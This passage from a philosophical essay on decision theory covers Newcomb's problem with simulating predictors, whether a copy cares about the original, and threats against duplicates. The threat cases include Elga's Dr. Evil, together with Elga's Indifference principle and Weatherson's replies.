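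The answer can matter when the visible box holds more money. Suppose it holds $600,000 and only the real participant's computer performs every operation twice, as a check for errors. If each machine contains one being, she is 1/2 confident of being the simulation. One-boxing then gains her $500,000 in expectation and costs her $300,000, so she takes one box. If the doubled operations produce two beings, who always act together, she could be any of three beings and is only 1/3 confident of being the simulation. One-boxing then gains her about $333,000 in expectation and costs her $400,000, so she takes both boxes, and the right choice would depend on whether the computer had error-checking.

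### Which reasons remain

The table covers the case where you know which method the predictor uses, and it is based on the ordinary idea that you can be a copy only if the copy is conscious. On Cooper and colleagues' wider idea, a predictor can count as a possible you even if it simulates nobody.

| Predictor | Identity: you might be the copy | Dependence: the prediction follows from your reasoning | Welfare: the copy can be helped or hurt |
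| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical, using categories | No | Not obviously, though your choice is still evidence about the prediction | No, because there is no copy |
| Coarse model of your reasoning | Only if it is conscious and its situation seems the same as yours | Yes, if it works through the steps that settle your choice | Probably only if it is conscious |
| Full simulation | Yes, if it is conscious | Yes | Yes, if it is conscious |

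## What a copy would want, and threats against copies

Even if the predictor's simulation is certainly conscious and you can't tell whether you are the simulation, you have no reason to take one box unless, as the simulation, you would want something that one-boxing causes. The simulation never receives any money, so the million can matter to it only if it cares about the person who collects it.

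### A simulation that cares only about itself

Neal considers a participant who, if she is the simulation, does not care what happens to the real participant. In that case she will soon cease to exist whatever she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. She should therefore decide as if she were real, which means taking both boxes under CDT and one box under EDT, for the usual reasons.

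In Neal's calculation, the $1,000,000 that one-boxing gains if you are the simulation drops to nothing. With a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation, her gain from one-boxing is

1/2 × $0 − 1/2 × $1,000 = −$500.

If she follows CDT, she no longer needs to know whether the simulation is conscious, because she takes both boxes either way.

A little concern for the real participant is enough to reverse the causal result. Suppose that, as the simulation, she would value a dollar for the real participant at w times a dollar of her own. She should take one box whenever

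1/2 × w × $1,000,000 > 1/2 × $1,000,

or when w is above 0.001. Many people care that much about strangers. If the visible box holds $100,000, w has to be above 0.1, which is more than many people feel for strangers but perhaps less than they would feel for someone who shares all their memories.

Armstrong (2011) makes the same point about Sleeping Beauty and related puzzles. He uses his anthropic decision theory to identify the right decision without first working out how likely you are to be each candidate. He finds that the decision depends on whether the agents are selfish or altruistic towards each other.

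Neal's own conditions for Newcomb's problem make selfishness hard to set aside. Under these conditions, participants have no wish to affect what any other participant receives. If the real participant counts as someone other than the simulation, then the simulation is indifferent to what the real participant receives. Neal instead assumes that you want to help the real participant whichever of the two you are.

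### Whether such indifference makes sense

Neal thinks it would be "bizarre" for a simulation to have no sympathy for the real participant. Their thoughts are nearly identical, and the simulation is never sure she isn't the real participant.

But being unsure who you are doesn't by itself give you a reason to help someone else. Imagine that you and a stranger wake up in separate rooms with no memories, and that one of you has inherited a fortune. Each room has a button. If the heir presses hers, the fortune shrinks by $1,000, and if the other person presses hers, it grows by $1,000,000. If you care only about yourself and follow CDT, you shouldn't press. If you are the heir, pressing loses you $1,000, and if you aren't, the extra $1,000,000 goes to the stranger.

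If the two of you could make a binding agreement first, you would both promise to press. The heir would end up $999,000 richer, and either of you might be the heir. So selfish people can have a reason to agree to help each other even when, under CDT, they have no reason to help without an agreement.

In a footnote, Neal doubts that the simulation's indifference is coherent. It requires a concern for "me" that is separate from concern for people who resemble me, however closely. But who I am changes from minute to minute, so he thinks I would also have no concern for my future self. Since every effect of a decision is in the future, such an egoist would have no reason to do anything.

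An egoist can reply that she cares about continuity. Tomorrow she will remember today and carry on with today's plans. The real participant won't remember anything the simulation thought while deliberating. The two share a past, but neither is the other's future self, so the egoist can look after her future self without caring about the real participant. Neal's argument shows that she has to say which people count as "me", and she seems able to do that.

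Her position is still uncomfortable. Before the predictor examined her, she wanted the person who would leave the building to be rich, and the simulation remembers wanting this. If the simulation now cares only about itself, it has stopped caring about that person merely because someone copied her.

eva has a livelier reply to people who claim to be selfish "even to the exclusion of other versions" of themselves. Did the person you were yesterday steal all your money and spend it on cocaine? Or suppose someone tosses a coin without showing you the result, and offers a tiny sum to "heads-you" and "tails-you" for betraying the other. Would both accept?

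The question about yesterday is close to Neal's footnote, and the egoist can answer it the same way. The coin is different because only one of heads-you and tails-you exists. You protect both because you don't know which one you are, and this requires no concern for anyone else. The real participant and a conscious simulation both exist, so an egoist who is one of them can be indifferent to the other.

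eva also suggests changing yourself so that all your versions work for their common good, perhaps giving more weight to the more real ones. A selfish follower of CDT has good reason to do this before the predictor examines her. It would cause a conscious simulation to take one box, and she would leave with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. But if she is already the simulation, she gains nothing by changing. The change also doesn't help if the simulation is a zombie and she can tell that she isn't one, because however much she cared about her other versions, CDT would still tell her to take both boxes.

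### What a ghost would want

The ghosts in eva's post have the same problem. A ghost in a prediction will never spend the money, so it is unclear why she should prefer a full box to her own comfort. eva answers that your preferences are about reality and the ghost shares them, so the ghost should choose whatever has the best real consequences.

A commenter under the post isn't convinced that ghosts would ignore their own interests. Suppose I want you to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. I could simulate you and cooperate only if your ghost does, but I could also reward or punish the ghost directly. You might then cooperate because you suspect you are the ghost, even if you don't care what happens to the real you.

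Rewards of this kind would make Neal's argument work for selfish participants. Suppose a selfish follower of CDT thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, and the predictor gives any simulation that takes one box a pleasant afternoon. If she values that afternoon at more than $1,000, she should take one box, and she no longer needs any sympathy for the real participant.

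Punishments can also work against the real participant. Suppose the predictor hurts a simulation that takes one box, and let H be the sum of money that would be as bad to lose. For someone who does care about the real participant, the gain from one-boxing is now

1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 − 1/2 × H,

which is negative if H is above $999,000. She takes both boxes, and so does the simulation. Nobody gets hurt, but the opaque box is empty and the real participant leaves with $1,000.

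Another commenter thinks eva is assuming that a ghost's choice always affects a real decision. People can imagine you in strange situations, and it doesn't matter what you do in them if nobody acts on the result. But a ghost who faces punishment has something at stake even if nobody acts on its choice.

eva calls the complaint about motives valid. The answer, eva suggests, must be something like the principle that coherent preferences can only be about reality, because someone who works for unreal rewards will only ever get unreal rewards. But the principle also has to convince the ghost, who is more confident that she is real. In Bomb, agents who follow eva's theory take the box with the bomb even if they expect the predictor to simulate their painful death, because they care more about saving their real selves a little money. eva isn't sure how they come to have that priority.

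The principle works well enough if ghosts feel nothing. If a predictor writes "she is in agony" in its notes, nobody is in agony, and you would be foolish to give up real money to change the notes. But if the ghost is a conscious simulation, her pain occurs in the computer or brain running her, so it is part of reality, and a preference about reality could include it. Elsewhere in the discussion, eva says the only trouble with ghosts having experiences is that "then maybe I have to care about how they feel". But the ghost would have to care too, and the argument depends on her choice.

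### Dr. Evil

A threat against a copy can work even if the copy's choice has no effect on the original. Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages, tells him that it has made a duplicate of him, Dup. Dup is in a replica of the base, reading the same message, and his experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's. If Dup performs the actions of surrendering in the next ten minutes, the Force will treat him well, and otherwise it will torture him.

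Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates. Before the message arrived, he might have planned to ignore any threat of this kind, since he was sure that he was Dr. Evil and that nobody could reach him. Elga argues that once Dr. Evil has read the message, he should think it equally likely that he is Dup or Dr. Evil, and should surrender.

Let T be how bad the torture would be for him, and E how much he values his plan. Refusing means he suffers T if he is Dup and keeps E if he is Dr. Evil. If he is equally likely to be either, he should surrender whenever T is greater than E. This argument needs only CDT and requires no prediction. The threat works because he doesn't know whether he is making Dup's choice, which decides what happens to Dup, or Dr. Evil's, which decides what happens to the Earth.

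### Elga's indifference principle

Elga calls two situations similar if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly the same to the people in them, apparent memories included. His principle, Indifference, is that similar situations deserve equal credence. It applies only once you are confident that someone else really is in a situation that feels like yours. You and an imaginary brain in a vat belong to different possible worlds, so Indifference doesn't require you to be 50% confident that you are a brain in a vat, and you can go on thinking that no such brain exists.

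He defends the principle with a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate in his sleep. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which has no effect on the duplication. When Al wakes up, Elga argues, three things are true:

1. He should be 10% confident in heads.
2. If he learned that he was Al, he should still be 10% confident in heads.
3. If he learned only that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, he should again be 10% confident in heads.

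The second claim implies that "Al and tails" is nine times as likely as "Al and heads". The third implies that "duplicate and tails" is also nine times as likely as "Al and heads". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since they add up to 90%, each is 45%. "Al and heads" is then 5%, which leaves 5% for "duplicate and heads". Adding the 45% and 5% for the two possibilities in which he is Al, Al should be 50% confident that he is Al.

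Elga supports the third claim with another version, in which the researchers let only one of the two wake up and put the other into a coma. Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up remembers being Al. If he trusted that memory, he would decide that the coin had landed heads, even if it had landed tails. Elga concludes that waking up is no evidence about how the coin landed, so the person who wakes should remain 10% confident in heads.

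Weatherson accepts much of this but not the last step. He distinguishes risk, where you have good reason to assign a particular probability (as with a roulette spin), from uncertainty, where you don't (as with a future nuclear attack). Al's coin toss begins as a risk, but when he wakes up he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, and he has no good basis for assigning a probability to being Al.

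Weatherson compares Al to Jane, who knows nothing about horses. Her neighbour Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to bet on, and Jane is 1/6 confident that it landed on two. Then she hears him celebrating a win, so the die landed on two if and only if horse two won. She has no idea how good that horse was, so her confidence that the die landed on two becomes as vague as her confidence that horse two won.

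Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) also reject this step. They argue that Elga's reasoning about the coma is circular, because it relies on a claim he could justify only by assuming Indifference.

On Weatherson's view, Dr. Evil can treat the two possibilities alike without giving each a probability of 1/2. He might give each a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8. If c is his credence in being Dup, he should surrender when

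c × T > (1 − c) × E.

At 0.2 this requires T to be more than four times E, and at 0.8 only more than a quarter of E. If the torture is ten times as bad as losing the plan, Dr. Evil should surrender at every value in the range. If it is twice as bad, different values give different answers. Weatherson allows that the range might run from 0 to 1, and then no finite threat would give the same answer at every value. Weatherson's reply therefore shows only that Dr. Evil's ignorance may give him very little guidance, not that he should refuse.

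Weatherson also thinks Indifference causes problems when there could be infinitely many duplicates. In one case, Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands six. Otherwise he releases him and makes two duplicates, then rolls again to decide whether to torture both or duplicate each of them twice, and so on. Whichever Odysseus you are, you face a fair die and a 1/6 chance of torture. But however many Odysseuses there are in the end, Dr. Evil tortures more than half of them, so Indifference seems to make the chance more than 1/2. Supporters of Indifference can avoid this conflict by giving up a plausible rule for combining probabilities, and Weatherson admits he hasn't refuted them outright.

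Elga himself has another worry. Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats that feel just as he does, each of which will suffer torture if it surrenders. The Force could respond with thousands of duplicates, and he with millions of brains. If the Force has n duplicates and Dr. Evil has m brains, all with equal credence, he should surrender only if

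(n − m) × T > E.

It makes Elga uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth should depend on a "brain race" like this.

Weatherson points out that Dr. Evil could escape Elga's indifference principle more easily if Elga doesn't strengthen it. The principle compares completely specific situations, down to the exact half-life of every element. If Dr. Evil learned of a new element whose half-life could have any of infinitely many values, he might give each exact value, and so each completely specific situation, a probability of zero. He would then give all these situations equal credence, as the principle requires, even if he remained certain that he was on the moon. Weatherson suggests a broader principle that would close this loophole.

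### If the duplicates feel nothing

Elga's duplicate is conscious by definition, since his experiences feel just like Dr. Evil's. The variations below aren't in Elga's paper, and they change only what the duplicate feels and what Dr. Evil cares about.

If the duplicates are conscious, the threat works even on the usual, completely selfish Dr. Evil, provided Elga is right about credence and the torture is bad enough. If he is Dup, he is the one who will suffer. Supporters of the policy view might still tell him to refuse. Before the message, he cared only about the man on the moon, and the best plan for that man was to ignore threats against duplicates. Whether he should follow that plan now depends on whether it ought to serve the man who made it or everyone who remembers making it.

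Suppose the duplicates are zombies, and Dr. Evil is sure of this and sure that he is conscious. He can infer that he is not a duplicate, so he should refuse. Indifference doesn't apply, since a zombie has no experiences. Dup will go through the same steps, wrongly conclude that he is not a duplicate, and also refuse. The Force will torture him, but nobody will feel it. In Newcomb's problem, the same mistake by a zombie simulation leaves the real box empty, but Dup's mistake doesn't harm Dr. Evil.

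He does need to be fairly sure that the duplicates are zombies. If the torture would be a hundred times as bad as losing his plan, he should surrender when he thinks the chance that Dup is conscious is above about 2% if he is a halfer, or 1% if he is a thirder.

A third Dr. Evil cares only about how things feel, and wants to destroy the Earth only for the pleasure of watching. If the duplicates are zombies, he can refuse even if he isn't sure that he is conscious. If he is a zombie, nothing that happens to him can be bad by his own standards, so T is zero. He should decide as if he were the man on the moon, for the same reason that Neal's indifferent simulation decides as if she were real.

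A man who minded injury for its own sake, whether or not he felt it, couldn't reason this way. If he also doubted that he was conscious, a threat against zombie duplicates might still move him, and it would fail only if he could rule out being one of them.

In Newcomb's problem, the real participant gets the prize, and nothing bad has to happen to the simulation. A zombie simulation can therefore cost you a million dollars, whereas a threat to torture a zombie duplicate gives most people nothing to fear. A selfish follower of CDT can ignore the possibility that she is the predictor's simulation, because the simulation has nothing to gain, but a selfish Dr. Evil has to consider that he might be Dup, who faces torture.

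Threats can also work on people who know who they are. In a variant of the Dr. Evil case, a scientist is about to launch a harmless probe, and she cares about her duplicate's pain as much as her own. The Force has painted the duplicate's room green and left hers white, and has told both of them so, but their choices will still match. Under CDT she should launch, because nothing she does can change what her duplicate decides. Under EDT or the policy view, she should give up the probe if she would rather lose it than have her duplicate suffer. If she knows the duplicate is a zombie, she can launch under any of these theories.
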